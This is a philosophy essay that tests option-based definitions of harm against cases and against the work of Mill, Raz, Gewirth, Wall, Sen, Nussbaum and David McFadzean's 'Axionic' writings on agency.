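# Defining harm as the reduction of another agent's options, and where the definition fails

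## What the definition says and how a definition of harm is tested

In moral philosophy, a definition of harm is a theory of what has to happen to someone for them to have been harmed. In one family of such theories, harming a person consists in reducing what that person can choose or bring about. This fits some familiar cases well. If a landlord locks a lodger in her room overnight, she can no longer go to the cinema or to her sister's. A thief who takes a carpenter's tools leaves him with the skill to build tables but not the means. An attacker who breaks a pianist's hand leaves her with a piano she cannot play. These victims lose different things, but each can do less than before, and it is natural to think that this is what makes the acts harmful.

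The legal philosopher Edwards gives a similar pair of cases in *Harm Principles*. When the local factories close, some people lose the opportunity to work there. A person with broken arms loses the ability to work at the factories that remain. A person needs both the opportunity and the ability to do something, so taking away either removes the option.

A philosopher who thinks that harm is a loss of welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person) will also call all three acts harmful, because the lodger is probably frightened, the carpenter is poorer and the pianist is in pain. Only cases in which an act reduces options or welfare but not both can show which of the two matters. Judging those cases requires a more exact statement of the idea.

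### Options, and what a definition has to settle about them

An option is something an agent could do or bring about if they chose to. An agent's option set contains every option the agent has in a situation, and the agent will realise exactly one of them. Options are complete alternatives, so if the carpenter can whistle while planing a door, planing while whistling is one option and planing in silence is another.

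An option-based definition defines harming someone as reducing their options. The simplest version, the plain option view, counts any reduction of an agent's options without consent as a harm, whatever the options are worth. Other versions count fewer reductions as harms, and they differ mainly in how they measure a reduction.

The obvious measure is the number of options, which depends on how finely one describes them. A carpenter with thirty tins of varnish has thirty ways to finish a table if each shade counts as an option, but only one if varnishing does, and the idea of an option doesn't settle which description to use. A theorist can avoid this problem by weighting options according to their worth, so that losing a few shades of varnish matters little and losing the only saw matters a lot. The theory then needs a standard of worth. If that standard is how well the person's life would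 go under each option, the definition starts to turn into the welfare view it was meant to replace.

Whether an act counts as harm also depends on the period over which options are counted. Tonight the lodger can do only what is possible in a bedroom, but over her whole life she has lost one evening. Edwards describes a restrictive view on which an act harms someone only if it diminishes their prospects in life, and on that view an airport search or a wait in a queue is usually harmless. Counting over a longer period also changes the verdict on helpful constraints such as compulsory schooling, which restricts a child for most of each weekday but gives them many more options later.

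Calling something a reduction requires a baseline, a situation with which to compare the victim's actual one. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, notes that many accounts of harm use one. Edwards shows how much depends on the choice of baseline with a case in which Doctor A maliciously gives a feverish patient a drug that prolongs the fever. If the baseline is the patient's condition just before the injection, Doctor A does no harm, because the patient was already feverish. If the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, the answer depends on what other people would have done. In this case Doctor A again does no harm, because Doctor B would otherwise have poisoned the patient, and the fever is no worse than that. If the baseline is the condition to which the patient is morally entitled, Doctor A harms the patient whatever Doctor B was planning. The three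 answers stay the same if we measure the patient's condition by what a person with a fever can still do.

A patient who consents to a general anaesthetic gives up nearly every option for two hours, but few people would say that the anaesthetist harms her. On the plain option view, this is because consent cancels the harm. Another explanation is that the loss is still a harm, but her consent removes her ground for complaint. Agreements to give up all later choices are harder for a theory that values options. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) defended the practice of treating a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void. He argued that the reason for leaving people's voluntary acts alone is regard for their liberty, and that someone who sells himself gives up any use of that liberty beyond the one act. Consent also counts for less when someone has obtained it by manipulation, which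 means distorting how the other person decides, without force or threats.

Existing theories answer these questions differently. Joseph Raz's autonomy theory defines harm as diminishing a person's prospects, which matter because people make their own lives by choosing among an adequate range of valuable options. Capability theories define harm as the loss of a capability, a real opportunity to be or do something that people have reason to value. A third approach defines it as a fall in empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. The rival theories that define harm in terms of welfare usually adopt the counterfactual comparative account, which DeGrazia and Millum defend in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*. On this account, an act harms a person exactly when that person would have been better off if the act had not taken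 place.

DeGrazia and Millum ask two questions that such theories can easily answer differently. Does ending the life of a terminally ill patient harm him if he wants to die and reasonably believes that he will never again have an acceptable quality of life? What if the patient is in an irreversible vegetative state and had no settled preferences about going on living? Death closes every option the first patient has, so an option-based theory that found no harm would have to rely on his consent or on the low worth of what he could still do. On a welfare theory, the answer depends on whether the remaining life would have been good for him. The second patient has no options left, so death would not reduce them.

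### Harm, wrong and the harm principle

Harming someone is different from wronging them. Edwards discusses the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's case of a stranger who enters a house without permission, naps in the owner's bed and leaves without anyone ever finding out. The stranger has wronged the owner but, on most accounts, has not harmed them. People can also lose out without being wronged. Mill's examples are competitive examinations and overcrowded professions, where those who succeed gain from the wasted effort and disappointment of the rest. He held that the losers have no right to protection from this suffering unless the winners used fraud, treachery or force.

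Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, separates harm from wrong with the example of a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. The billionaire has been wronged if a thief took the money but not if it simply went missing, and Rabenberg thinks the harm is the same either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg, by contrast, counted a setback to someone's interests as harm only when it results from wrongful conduct, so a professional who loses a tennis tournament is not harmed in the relevant sense.

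A definition of harm also has to separate harm in some respect from harm overall. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, imagines a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The twisted ankle is a pro tanto harm, meaning that the event is bad for her in one respect. Whether the event harms her overall depends on everything else it brings, including the goal. The distinction matters for option-based definitions because almost anything one person does to another closes some options and opens others. The plain option view implies that nearly everyone harms someone every day if it is a claim about pro tanto harm. If it is a claim about overall harm, it needs a way to weigh gains against losses, which again raises the difficulties of counting and weighting options.

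A definition of harm does not by itself settle what the law should do. The best-known view linking the two is the harm principle. In Mill's version, society may compel a person, through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to others, and the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill was explicit that harm to others does not always justify interference, and he used the examination candidates to illustrate this. Edwards points out that several different principles go by the same name. Feinberg's, for instance, treats preventing harm as a good reason for coercion and preventing serious offence as another.

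Mill's harm principle depends heavily on what counts as harm, but Mill never gave a general definition of the word. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, argues that if any negative effect on a person can count as harm, the principle will not protect liberty sufficiently. The plain option view has this problem. Someone who rents the last vacant shop on a street, or marries a person whom somebody else had hoped to marry, takes an option away from another person without asking. If that is harm, the principle no longer protects such conduct from legal interference, and some other principle would have to do so.

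Option-based definitions have the advantage of covering both the damage a law does and the damage it prevents with the same measure, since laws close options too. Edwards notes that laws often close more options than legislators intend, because people who fear prosecution also give up lawful activities close to the forbidden one, and their prospects suffer if those activities were part of a valuable project.

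The harm principle does not require a definition that counts every punishable act as a harm, either. The secret nap seems like something the criminal law may punish, and some critics conclude that defenders of the principle must either call the nap harmful or abandon the principle. Edwards replies that a prohibition can prevent harm even when a particular violation causes none. If the law allowed harmless trespass, more people would trespass, some would find the owner at home after all, and householders would spend money on locks or enjoy their homes less. A definition of harm can therefore exclude the nap while the harm principle still justifies the law against trespass.

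### How to test a definition

The philosopher Ben Bradley lists seven requirements for a theory of harm. Rabenberg adopts the list, with comments, and advises treating the requirements as guidelines rather than strict constraints. That seems right, since some of them are in tension. Five tests, which overlap with Bradley's list, matter most for definitions of harm in terms of options.

A definition of harm must count clear cases such as killing, beating, fraud and theft. Rabenberg thinks it must also count some losses to people who remain well off, such as a billionaire's loss of a thousand dollars or a brain injury that leaves a genius with average intelligence. A definition on which people suffer harm only when they end up with too few options would miss both. Pain that closes no option is harder to classify. Edwards reports the view that a painful visit to the dentist usually does no harm,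 because it takes no opportunity away from the patient. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people would call inflicting pain harmful without asking about the victim's choices.

A definition of harm should also cover every kind of victim. Rabenberg doubts that mice have wills but is sure that people can harm them. Breaking a man's arm also harms him, even if he is so depressed that he wants nothing at all. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) goes further and treats harm as something any living being can suffer, including organisms without consciousness. The words "if they chose to" make such cases difficult for an option-based definition. A plant has no options in that sense, and it is unclear how many a newborn child has.

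The definition also should not count everything as harm. The scope problem, as McLeod and colleagues call it, is how to narrow the idea of harm enough to leave room for basic liberties while still including the clear cases. They divide Mill's principle into two claims, that preventing harm to others is a moral reason for coercion and that it is the only one. They reject the second, but the scope problem remains even if harm is just one of several reasons for coercion. If being shocked or offended counts as harm, there is a reason to restrict speech whenever someone takes offence.

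The definition should also explain why harm matters. People have reason to avoid being harmed and moral reason not to harm others, so whatever the definition counts as harm should be worth caring about. Rabenberg warns against setting this standard too high, because minor harms are still harms. Bradley adds that a theory should identify what all harms have in common. The option-based definition does well here at first, because the lodger, the carpenter and the pianist all lose options. But if nobody would ever have wanted or used an option, it is not obvious why losing it should matter to anyone.

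Finally, a definition should not assume what it is supposed to explain. Raz held that one can harm a person simply by denying them what they are due. Tahzib argues in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that if we have to know what people owe each other before we can say who has been harmed, then harm cannot explain what people owe each other. Such a definition is also compatible with almost any political view. Tahzib shows that, without some further constraint, a defender of the Inquisition could claim to respect the harm principle by arguing that the state owes its subjects protection from damnation, and so harms them if it tolerates heresy.

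Tahzib accepts that this leaves the harm principle explaining almost nothing, and suggests that political philosophers might do better to argue directly about theories of justice. That works for someone who uses "harm" only as a label for conclusions reached on other grounds, but not for someone who thinks locking the lodger in was wrong because of what it stopped her from doing. That person must be able to say which options she lost, and how much they mattered, without first deciding which of them she had a right to keep.

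## Harm as lost autonomy

David McFadzean, who writes about what makes something an agent, mostly with artificial intelligence in mind, states the plain option view in its barest form. *Axionic Agency*, a glossary of McFadzean's terms, defines harm as the "non-consensual reduction of an agent's future option space", where an option space is an option set. The entry distinguishes harm from suffering, displeasure, frustrated preference and moral wrongness. The definition doesn't depend on what the lost options were worth.

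McFadzean's earlier definition did consider what the options were for. *What Counts as Harm* (June 2025) defines harm as the non-consensual degradation of an agent's capacity to pursue or maintain goals that the agent values. Destroying someone's tools counts, and so does gaslighting, because people who no longer trust their own judgement act less effectively. Taking offence doesn't count, and neither does romantic rejection, since a disappointed suitor can still pursue his goals as well as before. The two definitions disagree about a carpenter who loses a chisel he never meant to use, because he has one fewer option but is no less able to pursue his goals.

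Six months later McFadzean tried to measure the reduction. *The Physics of Harm* (2025) assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe and a probability is the weight of the branches where it happens. Imposing a 20 per cent risk of death is then already a harm, because the victim dies in a fifth of the branches by weight. For the size of the harm McFadzean uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

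D(P₂‖P₁) = Σ P₂(x) log₂ [P₂(x) / P₁(x)]

Here P₁ gives the probabilities of the futures the agent would face if no other agent interfered in a way that left it worse off, and P₂ gives those probabilities after the act. The baseline P₁ includes natural hazards, the agent's own decisions and whatever the agent has consented to.

If an act raises someone's chance of ruin from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, the divergence is about 0.62 bits. If a rescuer brings the chance back down to 1 per cent, the divergence is about 0.26 bits, which is also positive. If somebody fixes which of two equally likely and equally good careers a person will have, the divergence is 1 bit, more than for the increased risk of ruin. The formula measures how much the probabilities of a person's futures have changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. McFadzean accepts this and adds that a shift is harmful only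 if it is towards "negative outcomes", meaning outcomes that impair the agent's capacity to pursue valued goals. The measure therefore can't identify harm without a view about which futures are bad, which the plain option view was meant to avoid needing.

### Can a reflective agent do harm?

McFadzean also claims that an agent capable of reflecting on itself cannot coherently harm another agent. The argument appears in *Axionic AGI Alignment* (2025) and, a day later, in *The Non-Harm Invariant* (2025). An agent, for McFadzean, keeps its identity over time, models possible futures and chooses among them as its own. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, works out possible futures but doesn't own them, so nobody harms it by switching it off. The argument goes roughly as follows:

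1. A reflective agent counts itself as an agent because it meets certain criteria, and not because it is this particular being.
2. Anything else that meets the criteria is also an agent. To deny this, the reflective agent would have to give up the criteria by which it recognises itself.
3. Taking away another agent's options without consent amounts to denying that it is an agent.
4. An agent that does so therefore contradicts its understanding of itself, and a coherent one cannot do it.

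The idea that agents should apply their criteria consistently is hard to object to. If planning and choosing make me an agent, they make my neighbour one too. A very powerful agent might try to set the threshold for agency just above everyone else. McFadzean replies in *Axionic AGI Alignment* that agency is a type, not a degree, so humans qualify however simple they look. But the glossary describes agency as scalar, meaning it comes in degrees. An agent could then say that only a high degree matters, and showing that the threshold should be lower would take a further argument.

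The more serious problem is the claim that taking someone's options denies their agency. A landlord who locks his lodger in her room recognizes her agency, since he locks the door because he expects her to decide to leave. Threats and lies also depend on the victim's ability to make decisions.

In *The Non-Harm Invariant*, McFadzean describes four ways to reject the conclusion. A solipsist, who denies that other agents exist, will predict their behaviour badly. Someone who counts himself as an agent but excludes humans is drawing an arbitrary line. A paternalist replaces other people's preferences with his own, and a predator makes his own future less stable. The landlord need not be making either of the first two mistakes, and he isn't trying to run the lodger's life for her benefit. If any of the four descriptions fits him, it is the predator. But the objection to predation is that it has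 dangerous consequences for the predator, which may not be true for a careful landlord.

The definition also has trouble with attackers. McFadzean imagines someone about to release a pathogen to wipe out another agent. Blocking the release reduces the attacker's options without his consent, so the definition counts it as a harm. McFadzean answers that an attempt to destroy someone else's agency is not an exercise of agency, so stopping it does not override anyone. Most people would agree that the attacker should be stopped. But if harm is purely structural, as McFadzean insists, it is unclear why the victim's options should count and the attacker's should not. The obvious reason is that the attacker is in the wrong, which is a moral reason rather than a structural one.

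McFadzean greatly narrowed the claim within a week. On 12 December 2025, the rule was that no agent may collapse, diminish or override another's option set without consent. That would forbid opening a second bakery on a street that already had one. On 18 December, *The Axionic Injunction* (McFadzean, 2025), which lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, redefined harm as irreversibly forcing another agent out of its "semantic phase", roughly the stable framework of interpretation within which an agent's concepts and goals keep their meaning. The new definition permits competing with others, acquiring resources and displacing incompatible agents. It even permits destroying another agent if the victim consents or if the destroyer could not otherwise preserve its own phase. *Architectures for Semantic-Phase–Safe Agency* (McFadzean, 2026) again prohibits only irreversible collapse.

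The narrow definition no longer counts the bakery as harmful, but it also excludes nearly everything else. The lodger gets out in the morning, the carpenter can buy new tools, and the pianist with a broken hand still has her concepts and goals, so none of them has been harmed under this definition.

The argument for the rule changed as well. McFadzean now reasons that if agents routinely destroy each other's phases, coordination fails, the world becomes less predictable and the violators suffer along with everyone else. As with many arguments for cooperation, the problem is that an agent may lose far less by breaking the rule once than it would if everyone broke it. An agent much stronger than its neighbours might destroy one of them and lose nothing. The argument also rests on unusual premises. According to the *Axionic Agency FAQ*, all the framework's claims are conditional on its presuppositions,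 which include many-worlds quantum mechanics and moral subjectivism. None of this refutes the definition, because harm could still be the loss of options even if agents can inflict it without contradicting themselves.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth had made a similar but more careful argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978), leading to what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. *Precautionary Reasoning and AI Survival Strategies* summarises the argument in two steps. Any agent must value freedom and well-being, since nobody can act for a purpose without them. Universalising this thought then requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents.

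The full argument has a step about rights between valuing one's own freedom and well-being and respecting other people's. An agent who must have freedom and well-being has to claim a right to them. The only ground for the claim is being an agent with purposes, so every other agent with purposes has the same right. McFadzean's argument lacks this step. The step matters because a right is something other people are bound to respect, so if I claim one on grounds that apply equally to you, I can't consistently ignore yours.

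Gewirth argued that an agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because an agent who denied having it would have to accept that others may take them away, and nobody can accept this while regarding both as indispensable. This argument confuses two senses of "accept", letting others take something and thinking that they do no wrong by taking it. Suppose two shipwrecked swimmers reach for a plank that will hold only one of them. Each regards the plank as indispensable and will resist any attempt to take it, but neither has to think that the other does wrong by grabbing it. Universalising "my survival matters to me" gives each swimmer "your survival matters to you", and both can agree to that while they fight. They could reach "your survival matters to me" only by assuming that survival matters from everybody's point of view, which a selfish agent has not granted.

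McFadzean's argument has the same gap and no way to bridge it. Gewirth's principle also protects more, because it covers well-being as well as freedom. An attack on someone's health violates it whether or not the attack reduces their options. And Gewirthians don't treat all losses alike. *Precautionary Reasoning and AI Survival Strategies* uses Beyleveld and Pattinson's hierarchy of the goods that agents need. The plain option view has no such ranking, so losing a shade of varnish and losing a hand are both just reductions in options.

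### Raz on the autonomous life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz bases his ranking of options on an ideal of how to live. He wrote, "To harm a person is to diminish his prospects, to affect adversely his possibilities", a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the source of a family of views. One can harm people in this sense by depriving them of opportunities or of the ability to use them, or by frustrating the projects and relationships they have already taken up.

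Raz thought prospects matter because of autonomy, which he understood as being part author of one's own life. Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that Raz used "autonomy" both for an achievement, a life that someone has shaped by their choices, and for the capacity to live that way. Raz thought the capacity was valuable only because exercising it is. So options are valuable only for what they contribute to an autonomous life, and a person can have many that contribute nothing.

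The capacity for autonomy has three conditions. People need to be able to reason, plan and be aware of themselves to some degree. They also need an adequate range of options. Finally, they need independence, which for Raz meant that others do not coerce or manipulate them.

Raz used two imaginary people to show what an adequate range of options requires. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole with enough food and water to keep him alive. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and which way to face, but nothing he decides makes any difference to his life. The Hounded Woman is trapped on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously, but they are all about staying alive. Neither person is autonomous. An adequate range has to include large, lasting choices, such as those of friends and careers, as well as trivial ones. The man's case also shows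 why counting options doesn't help, since he has as many as anyone if eating now and eating in five minutes are different options.

Two further requirements concern variety and security. Over a lifetime, the options must let people use the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining, and occupying their minds. People must also be able to make choices that aren't all dictated by the need to protect the life they already have. Burra reports Raz's example of a threat to break a pianist's fingers unless he does as he is told. The threat leaves him without adequate options even if he could live well as something other than a pianist. If the threat were judged only by how good his future would be, it might seem much less serious.

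Some options also depend on institutions. Someone can regularly design buildings without being an architect, because being an architect involves social recognition. Similarly, living with a partner is not the same as being married to them. A government that abolished marriage would therefore remove an option from every unmarried person without using physical force against any of them.

### Why only valuable options count

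Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, and that the ideal of autonomy therefore requires only morally acceptable options. A man who can no longer torment dogs has lost an option, but not one that would have helped make his life autonomous in a valuable way. The ideal doesn't require pointless options either. Raz supposed that someone who wants to spend his time counting pebbles on a beach must think there is something good about it. If there isn't, his desire rests on a false belief, and counting pebbles will not serve his interests.

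Raz was partly answering a sceptical challenge, which he found in Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls, that people who praise liberty may really value something else, such as equality or a list of particular rights. After all, nobody thinks that freedom of religion and the freedom to be cruel to animals matter equally. Burra calls this the problem of discrimination. Raz responded by ranking freedoms by what they contribute to an autonomous life. A theorist who weights options faces the same problem and can use the same solution.

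Burra points out, though, that the reduction of options has a secondary place in Raz's theory of autonomy. If someone forces me at gunpoint to wear a green tie when I would have chosen the blue one, they hardly affect my prospects, but they treat me as if my decisions were not mine to make. This invades my autonomy but is barely a harm on Raz's definition. A government may also close options to promote people's autonomy, and Raz was more willing than Mill to accept paternalistic laws for that reason.

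Even the condition of independence may depend on moral judgement. Burra cites Alan Wertheimer's survey of how the law treats coercion in contracts, adoptions, plea bargains and confessions. It can take less pressure to release someone from a contract than to excuse a crime, and Wertheimer concluded that people mostly decide whether something was coercion by moral inquiry, rather than establishing that it was coercion first and drawing moral conclusions afterwards. Raz himself took a similar view of harm. As Tahzib notes, he made judgements about harm depend on prior judgements about rights and duties.

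### Prospect harm in the criminal law

Raz applied his definition to the law. He thought that governments may create worthwhile options and discourage repugnant ones, but may not coerce people to stop them doing something repugnant yet harmless. He objected that coercion subjects one person's will to another's, and that criminal penalties are indiscriminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prison can cut a person off from family life, work, the outdoors and politics, whatever the crime was. Raz thought that only preventing harm, understood as damage to autonomy, could justify so much damage to the autonomy of the person punished.

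Criminal lawyers took up the idea, which appears in the encyclopedia as "prospect harm". In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), John Gardner and Stephen Shute applied it to a rape whose victim is unconscious throughout and never finds out. Her prospects may be no worse afterwards. They argued that the rapist still gravely wrongs her by using her as a mere thing, and that forbidding the act is consistent with the harm principle because everybody's prospects would suffer if the law didn't forbid it. Edwards applies the same reasoning to the stranger's secret nap.

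In *Crimes, Harms and Wrongs* (2011), Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch gave harm a larger role than Feinberg had. Edwards explains that, on their view, preventing harm is both a reason to prohibit something and a condition that every prohibition must meet. Feinberg accepted the reason but not the condition, since he thought preventing serious offence could be enough to justify a prohibition. On Edwards's reading, Mill accepted only the condition, and thought a harm-preventing purpose removes an objection to coercion without giving a positive reason for it. Simester and von Hirsch agree with Feinberg that offensive wrongdoing gives the state a reason to criminalise it, but they think this reason is insufficient unless the prohibition also prevents harm.

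If harm means diminished prospects, an experience can be unpleasant without being harmful. A passenger who sees something disgusting on a bus will usually have the same prospects when she gets off, but abuse that makes her afraid to take the bus to work can diminish them.

Prospect harm also gives a fairly precise account of what punishment does. Edwards suggests that a life sentence would fail as a punishment if it left the prisoner's prospects untouched. A fixed fine may be meant only to take some money, but it can still diminish the prospects of someone on a low income. Prisoners also suffer harms that no court intended. Some are abused or become addicted, and some can't resume their careers after release. A suspect who is never convicted may lose prospects if people still believe the accusation, and an offender discharged without punishment still has a criminal record. Anyone deciding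 whether to create a new offence has to weigh all these harms against the harm it would prevent.

However, prospect harm seems too demanding as a general account of harm. A thief who takes a thousand dollars from a billionaire doesn't affect the billionaire's prospects. Rabenberg thinks that a theory of harm must count this loss, and it does seem odd to tell the victim that he hasn't suffered even a small harm. A prospect theorist can still justify a law that protects billionaires from theft by pointing to what would happen without it, but that doesn't explain how this theft harmed this billionaire.

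### Adequate, optimal and vital options

Part of the difficulty comes from Raz's idea that autonomy requires only an adequate range of options. If so, someone who has far more than that can lose a good option and be as autonomous as before, and it is unclear why the loss should count as harm. Steven Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that it is a mistake to think about options in terms of adequacy.

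Wall, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, treats autonomy as one component of welfare among several. He thinks autonomy makes a life better in one respect even if the person never wanted it. This brings the autonomy theory much closer to rival theories based on welfare, because on this view losing an option is bad because of its effect on the person's life.

People need options to be autonomous, even if they think clearly and endorse what they do, because autonomy depends partly on what would have happened if they had decided differently. Wall considers someone who deliberates over several options, picks one, and then learns that it was the only one available. This person would reasonably feel that the choice had lacked something.

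More options are not always better. Wall uses "robustness" for the number and variety of options, and gives two reasons against maximising it. People have an interest in being able to make binding commitments, and some options entice people away from their own plans. The quality of the options also matters, both how worthwhile they are and how well they fit the person's own outlook, because even excellent options do not help someone if none of them engages that person.

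Wall is not satisfied with Raz's test of adequacy, which is that options should exercise our innate drives. The Old Order Amish can move about, love, imagine and occupy their minds, but Wall doubts that their community offers enough options for autonomy. The test also leaves out differences between individuals. And a merely adequate range may be worse than one we could easily provide. Suppose Henry already has enough options, but another would interest him. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to give him that option, even if the burden on others outweighs that reason.

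Wall doesn't draw a conclusion about harm from this, but one follows fairly directly. If giving Henry the extra option would improve his position, then taking it away would worsen it, and the loss can count as a harm even though his remaining options are adequate. So a prosperous person can be harmed by losing something good. The drawback is that many more events then count as harmful, including much of what people do to each other in the ordinary course of business.

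Another way to define an adequate range is to list the kinds of choice that matter to nearly everyone, such as occupation, intimate relationships, associates and political activity, and to ensure people have several options of each kind. Wall objects with the case of a man who has organised his life around family farming. If market pressure drives family farms out of business, he may still have many occupations to choose from, but he has lost the one he needs to continue the life he chose. Wall calls such options vital options. Which options are vital depends on a person's history, because the longer people have been committed to something, the harder it is to replace. A neighbour who had only idly considered farming loses the same option when the farms close, but is affected much less.

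I think this is the best explanation an option-based theory can give of why breaking a pianist's hand is so much worse than breaking the hand of someone who has never played. It also makes it harder to promise everyone enough options, because preserving the farmer's way of life may mean holding back changes that other people need. Wall suspects that in a modern society no range of options is adequate for everyone.

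Wall therefore separates an interest in an option from a claim to it. The farmer has an interest in being able to farm, but he has a claim only if that interest is strong enough to justify imposing duties on others. A society that lets the farms fail for the sake of efficiency may be entitled to do so, but Wall thinks it should admit that it has put its economic interests ahead of the farmer's autonomy. Similarly, a justly convicted prisoner has forfeited his claim to an adequate range of options, but he still lacks an adequate range. This distinction is helpful for a theory of harm because it lets us say that the farmer has been harmed before we ask whether anyone had a duty to keep farming open to him.

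Wall also asks how much it matters who or what closes an option. A stranger might tell you that your car will probably get damaged if you park in a certain spot. You take this for a threat, then discover that there is building work overhead and the stranger was only warning you. Your parking options are no better than you had thought. Wall concedes that an unjust threat casts a shadow over the remaining options, which is large if the threat comes from a spouse or an employer, small if it comes from a passing stranger, and close to nothing if it comes from an impersonal government. By contrast, McFadzean's baseline in *The Physics of Harm* treats natural hazards as part of the background and counts only interference by other agents.

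### Bad options and the standard of worth

Wall mostly agrees with Raz about worthless options, but adds that turning down a bad option can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Immoral options are harder to dismiss, because people can pursue good things in wrong ways. Wall borrows Bernard Williams's version of the life of Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but the painting is worth doing. Gauguin has given so much of his life to art that the chance to go is probably a vital option for him. Wall concludes that Gauguin has an autonomy-based interest in being able to leave, but no claim to it.

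That is more believable than the view that Gauguin would lose nothing that matters if somebody stopped him at the harbour. Stopping him would set back something important in his life, but might still be justified. A theory that allows for both doesn't require McFadzean's idea that people who set out to wrong others have stopped acting as agents.

Weighting options by their worth deals with several of the problems that defeat the plain option view. Thirty shades of varnish no longer count for thirty times as much as one, and the man in the pit has options worth almost nothing. The weighting also explains why people should care about losing an option. But somebody has to decide what is worth doing. Part of the appeal of the harm principle was that people with very different ideas of a good life might still agree about when the state may use force. This is harder if they have to agree about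 the good life before they can identify a harm.

A council might want to demolish a convent to build a road, and offer the nuns flats and job training. If a life of prayer is worthwhile, the nuns lose a vital option and the harm is very great. An official who thinks prayer is a waste of time could apply the same definition and conclude that they lose little, or even gain. Raz gives the nuns some protection, because forcing them out would violate their independence whatever the convent was worth. He saw no reason in principle why governments should not act on any sound moral reason, and restricted only the means. But the size of the harm still depends on the official's opinion of prayer, so weighting options by their worth probably does not give a liberal solution to the scope problem that McLeod and colleagues describe.

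One could instead weight options by the person's own goals, as McFadzean did in *What Counts as Harm*. The nuns would then lose a great deal, whatever the official thought. So would the pebble counter if someone fenced off his beach, which I think is right, since he has built his days around counting pebbles. But people's goals adjust to what they expect to get. On this weighting, a girl who has grown up learning not to want an education loses hardly anything when someone closes her school.

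## Harm as lost capability

A girl loses a great deal when her school closes if we measure the loss by what she could have learned and become, rather than by what she wanted. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen assesses people's lives in roughly this way. In *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he uses "functionings" for the things people manage to do or be, such as being well fed or appearing in public without shame. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning that people have reason to value. A girl with a school nearby, parents who let her attend and enough time to study has the capability to be educated, even if she never goes.

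Opportunities also have to be available together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a poor single parent who can take a job with long hours or look after her children properly, but not both. If the council caused this by closing the nursery, she still has each opportunity but has lost the combination. Sen therefore describes a person's position by a capability set, which contains all the combinations of functionings the person could choose. It is much like an option set, with each option described by the kind of life it would involve.

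### Fasting and starving

Sen compares two people who are equally undernourished. One is too poor to buy food, while the other could eat but has chosen to fast for religious reasons.

Two people who are equally hungry may have lost different things. If a landowner seizes a poor woman's harvest, she loses both her nourishment and the opportunity to be nourished. A man who is fasting gives up only the nourishment, and can have it back whenever he likes. If thieves then empty his larder and he can't afford to refill it, he eats no less that day than he had planned, but he has lost the opportunity as well.

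Sen imagined being able to live in any of four ways and choosing the first. If the other three became unavailable, his life would seem to go on as before. He wrote only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss here, and he thought it largely right to judge living standards by functionings. He gave two possible explanations of the loss. The first is that the alternatives may have some value of their own. The second is that choosing a life when others are available may be a different functioning from living that way when nothing else is possible. Sen called functionings described this way "refined". On the second explanation, the thieves change what the religious man is doing, because he can no longer fast and can only starve.

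Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher after her society has closed most other occupations, including civil engineering, to women. Foster suggests that our evaluation might change even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway. Her salary and daily life would be the same, so a definition of harm based only on those would not count the loss of her other options.

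### Why removing a ramp harms some people and not others

Resources alone don't determine what someone can do. Sen describes two poor men, one of whom has a higher income and eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Capability theorists use the term "conversion factors" for whatever affects how much a person can get out of a resource. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bicycle makes people more mobile only if they are fit enough and know how to ride it, their society lets people like them cycle, and there are decent roads.

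Suppose a library removes the ramp beside its front steps. A student who can climb the steps uses the library as before, but a student in a wheelchair can't get in. Both still have library cards, and nobody has touched their money or their bodies, but the student in the wheelchair has lost a capability. If the library installs a lift on the same day, that student can still get in and hasn't lost the capability.

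How to repair a lost capability depends on what caused the loss. Wolff, a political philosopher writing about disability, traces people's opportunities to their internal resources, their external resources, and the social and material structure of their society. Money can replace a student's stolen wheelchair, but paying the student won't make a library with steps at its entrance accessible.

If capabilities depend on people's surroundings, however, some people can lose them because others get richer. Sen took from Adam Smith the point that appearing in public without shame requires better clothes in some societies than in others. More generally, taking part in social life costs more when other people are richer. If every other family in a village buys a car and starts meeting friends in the next town, the one family without a car may lose part of its social life. Its capabilities have shrunk,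 but it would be odd to accuse the neighbours of harming it by buying cars. A capability theorist still has to explain when such a loss is somebody's doing.

### Which capabilities count

Sen refused to draw up a fixed list of important capabilities because he thought communities should choose them through public reasoning. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that every government should bring each citizen up to a threshold level of each capability, because a life without them is not worthy of human dignity.

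A list like this makes it easier to say which losses matter. The choice between two brands of washing liquid doesn't normally affect anything on the list, but it would if one brand damaged people's health. The threshold is less useful for defining harm. Someone who robs a billionaire leaves him above every threshold, but as we have seen, a theory of harm should still count his loss. Nussbaum's view is consistent with this, because she offers the threshold as a minimum that justice requires and leaves open what justice requires above it.

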